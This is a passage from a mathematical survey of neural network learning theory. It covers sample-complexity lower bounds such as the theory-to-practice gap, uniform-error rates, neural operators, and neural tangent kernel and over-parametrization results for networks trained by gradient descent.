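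Very deep ReLU networks do have such a gap. Their error can be as small as $W^{-2s/d}$, but an algorithm with $m$ samples can only guarantee an error of about $m^{-s/d}$, so matching the network takes about $W^2$ samples. For $s = 2$, $d = 10$ and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, a network with $10^5$ weights exists, but finding it takes about $10^{10}$ samples, or 100,000 per weight. (With constants the number is similar. If the second derivatives are at most 1, interpolation on a grid of $11^{10}$ points, about 26 billion, has an error of at most 0.0125.) Packing more digits into each weight reduces the number of weights, but the digits still have to come from the data. For networks of fixed depth with error $W^{-s/d}$, the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

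A small average error takes as many samples, up to a constant factor, as a small error at every input. A function in the Hölder ball can have a bump in every empty cell at once, and the empty cells fill at least half of the cube. The root mean squared error for uniformly distributed inputs is therefore also at least of order $m^{-s/d}$.

### The sup norm under noise

With noisy samples, uniform accuracy costs an extra logarithm. In the bump argument for the minimax rate, the noise left a random error of about $\sqrt{K^d/n}$ in each of the $K^d$ cells. For the sup norm, the largest of these errors counts, and it is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$. Setting it equal to the bump height $K^{-s}$ gives the best possible uniform error,

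$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{s/(2s+d)} ,$$

which Stone's 1982 paper also establishes. For $s = d = 2$ and a million samples, this is 0.024, compared with 0.01 for the root mean squared error. For $s = 2$, $d = 10$ and an error of 0.01, the number of samples rises from $10^{14}$ to about $3.6 \times 10^{15}$.

Local polynomials and splines reach this rate. Least squares over neural networks is not guaranteed to, because the training error hardly constrains the network between data points and can even fall when the network fits noise with a spike. Among a million standard normal noise values, the largest is typically about 5 in absolute value. If large weights are allowed, three units can form a ridge of height 5 that is thin enough to pass through that one sample and miss all the others. Adding the ridge to a good fit lowers the sum of squared errors by about 25. It barely changes the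 $L^2(P)$ error, but it raises the uniform error to about 5. Clipping the outputs to a known range lowers the ridge but doesn't remove it.

In 2023, Masaaki Imaizumi proposed a remedy based on adversarial training. The training criterion uses the largest squared error within a distance $h$ of each $X_i$, instead of the squared error at $X_i$ itself, so a spike counts even if it lies between data points. Imaizumi found that the plain version is inconsistent, meaning that its error does not go to zero as the sample size grows.

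A linear fit in one variable shows what can go wrong. If $f$ has slope $b$, its largest squared error near $X_i$ is

$$\big(|Y_i - f(X_i)| + h|b|\big)^2 .$$

Multiplying out gives the ordinary squared error plus a penalty that includes the term $2h|b|\,|Y_i - f(X_i)|$. The noise stops the average of this term from shrinking as the sample grows, so the term keeps pulling the slope towards zero. With standard normal noise, $h = 0.1$ and unlimited data from $f_0(x) = x$, the line that minimizes the criterion has a slope below 0.1 instead of 1.

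Imaizumi's correction replaces the label $Y_i$ with a preliminary estimate of $f_0$ at each shifted input. The network then reaches the optimal sup-norm rate up to logarithmic factors. But the bound also contains the uniform error of the preliminary estimate, so another method, such as a kernel or nearest-neighbour estimate, must already be accurate everywhere. The theorem shows that a network can have the optimal uniform error, but it doesn't show that the network improves on the classical method that supplied its training labels.

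### From a small average error to a small largest error

A limit on how steep the error function can be rules out thin spikes. Let $e = \hat f - f_0$ be the error of a fit, and suppose that $e$ has Lipschitz constant 1, with distances measured by the largest coordinate difference. If $|e|$ reaches a maximum of $E$, it is at least $E/2$ everywhere within a distance of $E/2$ from that point. This neighbourhood has a volume of at least $(E/2)^d$, even if the maximum lies in a corner of the cube. For uniformly distributed inputs,

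$$\|e\|_{L^2}^2 \ge \left(\frac E2\right)^2\left(\frac E2\right)^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le 2\,\|e\|_{L^2}^{2/(d+2)} .$$

For $d = 10$ the exponent is 1/6. Leaving out the factor of 2, an $L^2$ error of 0.01 permits a uniform error of about 0.46. For a pyramid-shaped spike of slope 1, an exact calculation gives 0.37 at the centre of the cube and 0.66 in a corner. So even a function with slope at most 1 can have an $L^2$ error of 0.01 and still be off by 0.5 at some input. Guaranteeing a uniform error of 0.01 from this bound would require an $L^2$ error of about $10^{-12}$.

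The conversion therefore gives a poor sup-norm rate. For Lipschitz targets with ten inputs, least squares can reach an $L^2$ error of order $n^{-1/12}$, which the conversion turns into a sup-norm bound of order $n^{-1/72}$. The best possible sup-norm error is of order $n^{-1/12}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The conversion would give a better exponent if the difference between the network and the target were smoother, but a ReLU network has kinks, so its difference from a smooth target is at best Lipschitz.

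The assumption also restricts the network. Approximation theorems usually don't limit how steep the network is between the points used in the proof, and bit extraction relies on sudden changes. For $s \le 1$, a 2024 construction by Hong and Kratsios avoids steep networks by approximating every function in the Hölder class with a network that has the same smoothness $s$ and the same constant as the function. These networks have depth of order $\log d$ and need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ weights for an error of $\varepsilon$. This is the ordinary rate $W^{-s/d}$, without the doubled exponent.

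So we could restrict the fit to networks with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and still approximate every target with Lipschitz constant 1 at the ordinary rate. For $s = 1$ and noiseless data on a grid, a network in this class that matches the target at every grid point is off by at most twice the distance to the nearest grid point. Its uniform error is therefore of order $m^{-1/d}$, the best possible. With noisy data, the restriction only partly solves the problem. The difference of two functions with constant 1 can have constant 2, which raises the 0.46 in the example to 0.83. Ordinary training also doesn't keep the Lipschitz constant below a set limit.

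### Targets known only through their networks

So far we have assumed that the target is smooth. Many arguments for deep learning instead assume that small networks approximate the target well, whether or not it is smooth in the classical sense. Grohs and Voigtlaender define a class of such functions. In the simplest version, we fix the number of hidden layers $L \ge 2$, cap all weights at 1 in absolute value, and choose a rate $\alpha > 0$. A function $f$ with values between −1 and 1 belongs to the class if, for every $W$, some network with at most $W$ nonzero weights lies within $W^{-\alpha}$ of $f$ everywhere on the cube.

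By definition, networks approximate these functions at rate $\alpha$, which can be as large as we like. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best uniform error from $m$ noiseless samples falls like $m^{-\beta}$ with

$$\beta = \frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \left\lfloor \frac{L+1}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

This holds for both deterministic and random algorithms, and it is exact up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $m$. The exponent $\beta$ stays below $1/d$ however large $\alpha$ is. If the weights may grow like $W^\theta$, $\gamma$ increases by $\theta(L+1)$ and the rate drops further. If the depth may grow without limit, $\beta$ is zero, so no negative power of $m$ bounds the error.

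For two hidden layers, ten inputs and $\alpha = 1$, the rate is $\beta = 1/20$. Ignoring constants, a network with 100 weights is accurate to 0.01, but finding an equally accurate function takes $10^{40}$ samples. Even in the limit of infinite $\alpha$, it would take $10^{20}$ samples. This mismatch is called the theory-to-practice gap, a name Adcock and Dexter coined for a similar mismatch in experiments.

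The number $\gamma$ measures how steep a network with bounded weights can be. One layer can copy a value to many units and the next can add up the copies, so each such pair of layers multiplies the slope by at most the number of weights. A network with $W$ weights therefore has a slope of at most order $W^\gamma$. Consider two inputs at a distance $r$ from each other. A function $f$ in the class changes between them by at most about

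$$W^{\gamma}\,r + 2W^{-\alpha}$$

for every $W$. Choosing $W = r^{-1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$ makes both terms of order $r^{\alpha/(\alpha+\gamma)}$. So every function in the class has Hölder smoothness $\alpha/(\alpha+\gamma)$, which is always below 1, and simply copying the value of the nearest grid point already gives the rate $\beta$.

No algorithm does better, because the class contains bumps as high as this smoothness allows. To build one, Grohs and Voigtlaender add up $d$ tents, one for each coordinate, subtract $d - 1$ and clip the result to values between 0 and 1. The bump is positive only on a small cube of half-width $1/M$, where all the tents are positive. Clipping takes a second hidden layer, so the theorem needs $L \ge 2$. With about $W$ weights, the bump can have a height of order $W^\gamma/M$. Networks with fewer weights must also approximate it at the required rate, and the zero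 network does so if the height is at most of order $W^{-\alpha}$. Balancing the two limits gives a height of order $M^{-\alpha/(\alpha+\gamma)}$, and with $M$ of order $m^{1/d}$ the bump fits between the sample points.

In the example, $M$ is $10^4$, so the bump can sit in any of about $10^{40}$ places. Writing down its place takes only 133 bits, but an algorithm that can only look up values has to search for it. In general, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that about $k$ bits are enough to describe any function in the class to an accuracy of $k^{-\alpha}$, up to logarithms. In a Hölder ball, the error shrinks with the same exponent, $s/d$, whether we count bits or samples, but in the network class a short description doesn't help an algorithm find the function.

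Fixed-depth networks with bounded weights approximate the Hölder ball at rate $W^{-s/d}$, so, up to a constant factor, the ball lies inside the class of functions that networks approximate at rate $\alpha = s/d$. For $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, $m$ samples recover functions in the ball at rate $m^{-1/5}$. If we know only that networks approximate the target at rate $\alpha = 1/5$, the guaranteed rate falls to $m^{-1/60}$ or worse. The gap theorem concerns this much larger network class, so it does not contradict the rate $m^{-s/d}$ for Hölder functions.

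### Average error on the network classes

The network classes are easier to learn if we measure the $L^2$ error for uniformly distributed inputs. A single hidden bump occupies a volume of about $1/m$, so its $L^2$ norm is about its height times $m^{-1/2}$. Unlike a function in the Hölder ball, a function in the network class cannot freely have a bump in every empty cell, because each bump requires additional weights.

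Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that some algorithm has an $L^2$ error of order $m^{-\beta}$ for every $\beta$ below $\alpha/(2\alpha + 2)$, a rate that does not depend on $d$ and approaches 1/2 for large $\alpha$. They also show that no algorithm has a rate above $1/2 + \alpha/(\alpha + \gamma)$, which is always below 3/2. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, lower this limit to

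$$\frac12 + \frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma} .$$

The proof places one bump at a random location with a random sign. Cubes of side $\frac12 m^{-1/d}$ around the $m$ sample points have a total volume of at most $2^{-d}$, so a random location lies outside all of them with probability at least 1/2. In ten dimensions, this probability is above 99.9%.

The table shows the exponents of $m$ for ten inputs, two hidden layers and weights of at most 1.

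| Approximation rate $\alpha$ | Uniform error, exact | $L^2$ error, achievable | $L^2$ error, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| limit of large $\alpha$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Grohs and colleagues leave open whether their limit is sharp. In high dimensions the limit is close to 1/2, the rate at which random sampling estimates an average. At that rate, an $L^2$ error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 samples, which is realistic, and halving the error requires four times as many. The achievable rates describe only the number of samples, and the algorithm behind them may take far too long to run.

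The number of samples limits accuracy even when estimating a single number, the average of $f$ over the cube. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that no method reaches a rate above 2, or above 1 if the depth may grow without limit. Plain random sampling reaches a rate of 1/2.

### An explicit count for small networks

Rates describe what happens as the error goes to zero and leave open whether the effect appears at practical accuracies. Berner and colleagues therefore prove a bound with explicit constants. Their target class contains every ReLU network with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of width $3d$, and weights of at most $c$ in absolute value. To guarantee a uniform error of 1/1024 for all of them, an algorithm needs at least

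$$m \ge \left(2\,c^{L+1}\,(3d)^{L-1}\right)^d$$

samples.

For $d = 10$, $L = 2$ and $c = 1$, the networks have 1,291 parameters and the bound is $60^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{17}$ samples. The paper's own example has 15 inputs, six hidden layers, weights up to 2 and 11,116 parameters, and the bound is about $10^{160}$ samples. These bounds hold even if the algorithm is given the exact architecture and chooses its sample points one by one.

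These numbers are large mostly because networks in the class can be very steep. Apart from constants, the lower bound is the steepest slope a network in the class can have divided by the error, all raised to the power $d$. The upper bound has the same form and comes from piecewise constant interpolation. For the network with 1,291 parameters, the upper bound is about $4 \times 10^{69}$, more than $10^{51}$ times the lower bound. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is optimal.

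Stronger limits on the weights reduce the number of samples considerably. Suppose the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 1, and so do the squared biases. For $d = 10$, the lower bound then requires more than one sample only if the error must be below 1/7,680. The bound still grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as the required error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so regularization delays the exponential growth but doesn't remove it.

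By contrast, the number of samples needed for a given $L^2$ error grows only polynomially with $d$, because the $L^2$ bound depends on the entropy of the class, as in the oracle inequality. Berner and colleagues stress that this guarantee assumes an exact least-squares fit, which may be infeasible to compute. Their lower bound for the uniform error holds regardless of computing time.

### When the input is itself a function

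A neural operator is a network whose input is a function, such as the initial temperature along a rod, and whose output may be another function, such as the temperature an hour later. Each sample is a complete input function with its output, and in scientific applications producing one often requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation. Grohs and colleagues show that the gap also exists for two common designs. Deep operator networks reduce the input function to finitely many numbers and pass these to an ordinary network. Integral-kernel operators, which include the widely used Fourier neural operator, combine values from the whole input function in every layer.

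The results for both designs concern classes of operators that the networks approximate at a given rate $\alpha$. If the random input functions vary independently in infinitely many directions, as a sine series with independent random coefficients does, no algorithm can have an average error, measured in $L^2$, that falls faster than $m^{-1/2}$, whatever $\alpha$ is. The best possible rate for uniform accuracy on a compact, convex, infinite-dimensional set of inputs is zero.

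The proof embeds the finite-dimensional problem in the operator problem. An operator can reproduce any function of $d$ variables in the original class by applying it to $d$ coefficients of the input function. The limit $\frac12 + \frac1d$ therefore applies for every $d$, and it falls to 1/2 as $d$ grows. The limit of $1/d$ for the uniform error falls to zero in the same way. Grohs and colleagues conclude that the barrier to accurate operator learning is the information in the samples rather than the expressive power of the model. Stronger assumptions change this result too. They cite work showing that the error falls like a power of the number of samples for holomorphic operators, which are smooth in a very strong sense.

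### What more knowledge of the target changes

All of these lower bounds describe the worst case. For every algorithm there is some target on which it does badly, and in the proofs this target is a flat function with one tiny bump. Berner and colleagues leave open whether most functions in the class are similarly hard. They defend the choice of class by arguing that a method that fits networks to an unknown function ought to succeed at least when that function is itself a network. This is a reasonable test of a general-purpose method, but we can infer little from it about targets from physics or economics, because we usually have reason to believe they don't have this shape.

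Berner and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can avoid the barrier by using knowledge of the target. If polynomials approximate the target well, one can fit a polynomial to the samples and then write it as a network using the multiplication modules from the second section. Most of the weights are then fixed in advance, so this procedure differs from ordinary deep learning.

High smoothness has a similar effect. For $s = d = 10$ and an error of 0.01, we counted 9.2 million Taylor coefficients earlier, so about that many samples should be enough if we again ignore the constants in the error. For the network class with ten inputs, the number of samples needed was at least $10^{20}$, however large $\alpha$ was.

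Knowing that the target is Lipschitz helps much less. Grohs and colleagues expect the gap to persist under this extra condition, and a short argument supports this for the uniform error. Lowering the hidden bump to a height of order $1/M$ keeps its slope bounded. The bump remains in the network class and still fits between the samples, so the rate cannot exceed $1/d$.

Compositional structure, which removed the input dimension from the approximation rates, does not remove it here. Suppose we know that

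$$f(x) = g\big(u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_d(x_d)\big),$$

where $g$ and all the $u_i$ have smoothness 2. Up to logarithms, networks approximate such functions at rate $W^{-2}$ for every $d$. But let each $u_i$ be a bump of width $1/K$ and height of order $K^{-2}$, and let $g$ be zero until its argument exceeds the sum of $d - 1$ of these heights. Then $f$ is nonzero only inside one small cube. Since $g$ has smoothness 2, it can rise there to the square of the remaining height, which is of order $K^{-4}$. With $K$ of order $m^{1/d}$, the uniform error is at least of order $m^{-4/d}$. An error of 0.01 then takes about $10^5$ samples for ten inputs, but $10^{50}$ for a hundred. A good $L^2$ rate for a compositional class therefore does not carry over to the sup norm.

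No other activation function is known to avoid the barrier. In *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces*, Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023) prove a similar result for networks built from the square of ReLU, where the uniform rate is at most $8/d$. According to Grohs and colleagues, the question is open for smooth activations such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU common in neural operators.

Knowing the target's derivatives at the sample points does not help, because a bump that is zero near a sample also has zero derivatives there. Averages over whole regions might help, since a hidden bump would change them slightly. Grohs and colleagues expect the lower bounds to hold in general even with such data, but think that combining the data with a narrower class of targets could give better rates.

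## What is proved about networks trained by gradient descent

The least-squares theorems do not bound the gap $\Delta$ between the trained network and the best fit. Most proofs about gradient descent don't estimate this gap either. They consider networks with so many units that training needs to change each weight only slightly, and they compare the trained network with a good network near its starting point instead of with the global minimum, which would fit the noise in such a large class. Several of these theorems prove optimal regression rates, but only for networks far too wide to be practical.

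### A network that is linear in its weights

Let $w$ be the list of all weights and $w_0$ their random starting values. Close to $w_0$,

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla f_{w_0}(x)\cdot(w - w_0),$$

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right side is still a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in $w$, so its squared training error is convex and has no bad local minima.

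With half the average squared error as the loss and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on this linear model changes its output at $x$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)\,K(X_i, x), \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla f_{w_0}(x)\cdot\nabla f_{w_0}(x') .$$

An error at $X_i$ therefore changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to $K(X_i, x)$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced $K$ in 2018 and called it the neural tangent kernel. $K$ depends on the random starting weights, but it approaches a fixed function as the width $N$ grows.

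For one hidden layer of ReLU units, we can work out the limit by hand. Let the inputs have length 1, let the output weights be $\pm1/\sqrt N$ and stay fixed, and leave out the biases. The gradient with respect to a unit's incoming weights is $\pm x/\sqrt N$ if the unit is active at $x$ and zero otherwise. So $K(x,x')$ is $x\cdot x'$ times the fraction of units that are active at both inputs. If the angle between the inputs is $\theta$ and the incoming weights point in random directions, this fraction tends to $(\pi - \theta)/(2\pi)$, and

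$$K(x, x') = \cos\theta\;\frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi} .$$

The kernel is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ also explains why the linear model is accurate. The output can change by 1 if the weights of each of the $N$ units change by only about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. Few units then switch on or off at any given input, so the gradients stay nearly constant during training.

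### Slow learning of high frequencies

Suppose the network starts with output zero everywhere. Collect the errors at the data points in a vector, and let $G$ be the matrix with entries $K(X_i, X_j)/n$. Each step multiplies the error vector by $I - \eta G$. Along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error shrinks by the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step, so after $T$ steps the network has fitted the fraction

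$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^T$$

of that component of the data.

| $\eta\lambda$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A component is mostly fitted once $T$ exceeds $1/(\eta\lambda)$. With many data points, the leading eigenvectors resemble the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are the functions that averaging against $K$ only multiplies by a constant. For inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines.

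*On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves that for deep fully connected ReLU networks, the $i$-th eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is of order $i^{-(d+1)/d}$. The proof covers general domains and input distributions, whereas earlier proofs needed uniform inputs on a sphere or a single input variable. A sphere of dimension $d$ has about $k^d$ harmonics of frequency up to $k$, so a component of frequency $k$ has an eigenvalue of order $k^{-(d+1)}$. Doubling a component's frequency therefore multiplies the time needed to learn it by about $2^{d+1}$, which is 8 for $d = 2$ and 2,048 for $d = 10$. This tendency to learn low frequencies first is called spectral bias.

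### Early stopping as a choice of capacity

Within each frequency component, the network fits noise at the same speed as signal. Noise is spread evenly over all components, while a smooth function is concentrated in the low frequencies, which the network fits first. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the signal and leaves out most of the noise.

After total training time $t = \eta T$, the network has fitted the components with eigenvalues above $1/t$. For the ReLU kernel, there are about $J = t^{d/(d+1)}$ of these. If $f_0$ has smoothness $s$, the components still missing contribute a squared error of about $J^{-2s/d}$, and the fitted noise contributes about $J/n$. This is the same balance as for exact least squares, with $J$ in place of the capacity $M$. The best stopping time and the resulting squared error are of order

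$$t = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The number of weights no longer controls the capacity. For $s = d = 2$ and a million samples, training should stop at about $t = 1{,}000$, after fitting about 100 components.

A penalty on the squared weights has a similar effect. In kernel ridge regression with penalty $\mu$, the fitted fraction is $\lambda/(\lambda + \mu)$, which is also near 1 for large eigenvalues and near 0 for small ones. Hu, Wang and colleagues prove in *Regularization Matters* (2021) that gradient descent with such a penalty brings a one-hidden-layer ReLU network close to kernel ridge regression. They also show that with neither the penalty nor a carefully chosen stopping time, the error stays above a positive constant.

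*Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* shows that, with one input variable, the fully trained network is close to the function that connects the data points with straight lines.

The interpolant of independent noise values with variance 1 has variance $u^2 + (1-u)^2$ at a fraction $u$ of the way between two neighbouring points. This variance averages 2/3 over $u$, so the squared error stays near 2/3 however many samples there are. The same 2023 paper proves that training with early stopping achieves the optimal rate for targets in the kernel's function space.

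### What the ReLU theorems cover

The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space contains the functions $f = \sum_i a_i \phi_i$ for which $\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$ is finite, where $\phi_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. For the ReLU kernel on a sphere of dimension $d$, this sum is finite exactly when the function's derivatives up to order $(d+1)/2$ are square-integrable. For $d = 10$, a target function in this space therefore needs such derivatives up to order 5.5.

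Suh, Ko and Huo (2022), in *A Non-Parametric Regression Viewpoint*, study deep ReLU networks with targets in this space. For uniform inputs on the sphere, their squared error and that of Hu and colleagues are of order

$$n^{-(d+1)/(2d+1)},$$

which is the usual rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ with $s = (d+1)/2$. The exponent stays above 1/2 in every dimension, but only because the required smoothness grows with the dimension. Suh and colleagues also find that plain gradient descent does not recover the target from noisy data without early stopping.

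Li and colleagues point to a possible gap in both proofs. A bound on the average error requires a wide network to approach the kernel method uniformly over all inputs, which does not follow from convergence at each fixed input. They prove uniform convergence for deep ReLU networks. They also extend the optimal rate from the kernel's own space to a scale of spaces, in which a power of $\lambda_i$ replaces $\lambda_i$ in the sum.

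On the sphere, this scale corresponds to mean-square smoothness of different orders, and a Hölder function of smoothness $s$ has mean-square smoothness of every order below $s$. This suggests that early-stopped ReLU networks can also come arbitrarily close to the exponent $2s/(2s+d)$ for Hölder functions, at least where the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem's only condition on width is that it be "sufficiently large". *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (2023) has the same kind of width condition for networks with skip connections, and its stopping time agrees with the formula above for $s = (d+1)/2$.

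Architecture can matter even at infinite width. For the network without biases, writing $z = x \cdot x'$ turns the kernel into

$$K = \frac z4 + \frac{z\arcsin z}{2\pi} .$$

The second term is even in $z$, so every function this kernel can fit is a linear function plus an even one. It cannot learn $x_1x_2x_3$ on the sphere, however much data or training it gets. Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, remove this defect with extra features that record which units are active at the start. These features add the same term to the kernel as trainable biases that start at zero would.

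### Smooth activations and an explicit width

In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the optimal kernel rate for a single fully connected deep network and state how wide it must be. The activation must be bounded and have two bounded, continuous derivatives, so the result covers the hyperbolic tangent but not ReLU. The inputs lie on the unit sphere and the outputs between −1 and 1.

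Two conditions describe the problem. The source condition bounds the target's coefficients by

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i^{2\beta}} \le B^2$$

for some $\beta > 0$, where $\beta = 1/2$ gives the kernel's own space. The capacity condition is

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu} \le c\,\mu^{-\gamma} \quad\text{for all } \mu > 0,$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above $\mu$, and eigenvalues of order $i^{-1/\gamma}$ satisfy the condition.

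If $2\beta + \gamma > 1$, gradient descent with a constant step size and about $n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ steps has a squared error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, up to logarithms. The width must be at least of order

$$C^L\,d\;n^{(2\beta+4)/(2\beta+\gamma)},$$

where $C$ depends on the activation. For $\beta = \gamma = 1/2$ and 1,000 samples, the error is about 0.01 after 100 steps, but the width is about $10^{10}$ units per layer, even without the factor $C^Ld$. Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rate with a smaller step size and a width of about $10^{12}$.

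The network must be wide enough to stay close to the kernel method throughout training. Zhou and colleagues bound the squared difference between the two by about $C^Ld\,t^4/N$, again with $t = \eta T$. Part of this difference comes from the random kernel at width $N$, which is within order $N^{-1/2}$ of its infinite-width limit. An earlier bound for deep ReLU networks had order $N^{-1/6}$. Ignoring constants, a deviation of 0.01 requires a width of $10^4$ under the $N^{-1/2}$ bound and $10^{12}$ under the $N^{-1/6}$ bound.

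The actual difference may be much smaller than these bounds. In an experiment with five-dimensional inputs and widths from 64 to 512, Zhou and colleagues found that the network's test error approached that of the kernel method as the width grew.

The initialization limits what the depth contributes. Each unit in the last hidden layer has a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight, which makes the initial output zero. The twins also cancel the initial gradients of all earlier layers, so the kernel comes from the last hidden layer alone.

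The source condition is also very strict. The kernel of a network with hyperbolic tangent activation is infinitely differentiable, so for uniform inputs on the sphere its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $i$. The coefficients of a function that satisfies the source condition must then also fall faster than any power of $i$, which makes the function infinitely differentiable. A target with a single kink, such as $|x_1|$, fails the condition for every $\beta > 0$. The theorem's optimal rate therefore does not extend to Hölder classes.

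### Hölder rates from random subnetworks

In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression estimate*, Kohler (2024; journal version 2026) argues that smoothness conditions defined through a kernel are hard to interpret, and assumes Hölder smoothness directly. His network, like the earlier one by Kohler and Krzyżak, consists of many small networks with logistic activation side by side. For every $s \ge 1/2$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, gradient descent on all the weights reaches a squared error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)+\epsilon}$.

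The proof relies on having a very large number of random subnetworks. An approximation theorem supplies a good network that is made of small parts and imitates local Taylor polynomials. If each part has 100 inner weights, and each weight must fall into a prescribed thousandth of its range, then a random subnetwork matches a given part with probability $10^{-300}$. Among many more than $10^{300}$ subnetworks, some will therefore almost certainly match each part. Gradient descent then only has to find the output weights.

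Having many matches also reduces how far the weights must move during training. If $k$ copies replace one part with output weight $c$, each needs an output weight of only $c/k$, and the squares of these weights sum to $c^2/k$. With enough copies, a good network lies very close to the starting point. There the network is nearly linear in its weights, so an argument from convex optimization shows that gradient descent reaches almost the same training error as this nearby network. The weights also stay bounded, which limits the capacity of the networks that training can reach and prevents overfitting.

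In *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) replace the loss of $\epsilon$ in the exponent with a logarithmic factor. They start from one wide logistic network and prune it before training so that each unit after the first hidden layer stays connected to only $r$ randomly chosen units in the previous layer. The output weights start at zero. The initial weights between hidden layers are drawn uniformly from a fixed interval, and those from the inputs are drawn uniformly from an interval whose length grows like $n^{1/(2s+d)}\log n$.

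The step size adapts to the data. Each step first tries the size $1/n$ and halves it until the training error falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient, or until the step size reaches a preset minimum. Training stops when the step sizes add up to 1. The expected squared error is then at most of order

$$(\log n)^{4dL+3}\; n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The theorem requires $r \ge 4(s+d)^2$, at least $\log_2(s+d)$ layers, and a width that grows faster than

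$$n^{\,8L\,r^{L-1}(d+1)+10} .$$

For $s = d = 2$, two hidden layers with $r = 64$ are enough, but the width must exceed the order of $n^{3{,}082}$, which has more than 9,000 digits for 1,000 samples. Kohler's earlier theorem requires more than $n^{43{,}062}$ subnetworks in the same case. The logarithmic factor is $(\log n)^{19}$, and even with a constant of 1, the bound stays above 1 until $n$ is about $10^{61}$.

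The method works with networks of ordinary size. In simulations with one input, Kohler and colleagues used a width of 2,000, four layers and $r = 8$, and chose the input-weight range and stopping time on held-out data. At the higher of two noise levels, the median squared error with 400 samples was 0.0035, compared with 0.0033 for a smoothing spline. The theorem does not explain this result, because the width is far too small and the test function jumps at $x = -0.5$, so the function is not in any Hölder class.

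A second theorem in the paper replaces $d$ by $d_*$ in the exponent when the inputs lie close enough to a $d_*$-dimensional surface. The allowed distance from the surface shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/(2s+d_*)}$, and the range of the input weights must be set using $d_*$.

### How these proofs use approximation theory

None of these proofs uses the size-optimal networks of approximation theory. The kernel proofs expand the target in eigenfunctions and need no approximating network. Kohler's proof needs one, but it takes the parts from random subnetworks and uses training only to fit the output weights. A random search would be unlikely to find a network that packs digits into its weights, because each extra digit makes a match ten times less likely.

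For $s = d = 2$ and a million samples, exact least squares needs a network with about 100 weights, ignoring constant factors, while the theorem for pruned networks requires a width above $10^{18{,}000}$.

Training the inner weights also does not improve these rates. Kohler remarks that the same rate holds if these weights keep their random starting values and gradient descent changes only the output weights. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) extends the theorem to data that depend on each other over time, and likewise states that learning the inner weights "is not important". The proofs therefore explain how gradient descent can match a good classical method on smooth functions, but leave open what it gains by learning features.

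### What a fixed kernel cannot adapt to

With a fixed kernel and stopping time, the fitted function is linear in the labels. On some classes, every linear method is worse than the best nonlinear one. The variance of a linear method does not depend on $f_0$, and its squared bias is convex in $f_0$. If its error is small on every function in a class, it is therefore equally small on all averages of those functions, which may form a much larger class.

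One example is the class of functions on the unit interval that jump once from 0 to 1 at an unknown place. Their averages include every increasing function from 0 to 1. Averaging the labels over windows of width $h$ gives a squared error of order $h$ from the blurred jump and $1/(nh)$ from noise. The best width, $h = n^{-1/2}$, gives an error of about 0.001 for a million samples. Least squares over small networks with one steep ramp can find the jump and has an error of order $(\log n)/n$, or about 0.00001 for the same sample size.

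*On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* proves a separation between deep networks and linear methods for a simple non-convex class and for functions with very sparse wavelet coefficients. Hölder balls are convex, and splines, which are linear methods, reach the minimax rate on them, so these classes cannot show any advantage of feature learning.

A fixed kernel also cannot single out the directions that matter. On the sphere, all harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, so learning one takes as many samples as learning all of them. In 500 dimensions, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ harmonics of degree five. This may partly explain why the networks of Ghorbani and colleagues had difficulty, even with 250,000 samples, learning a function that varied in only one direction but had no component of degree four or less. However, those networks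 had only 100 units per layer, so the kernel may not describe them well.

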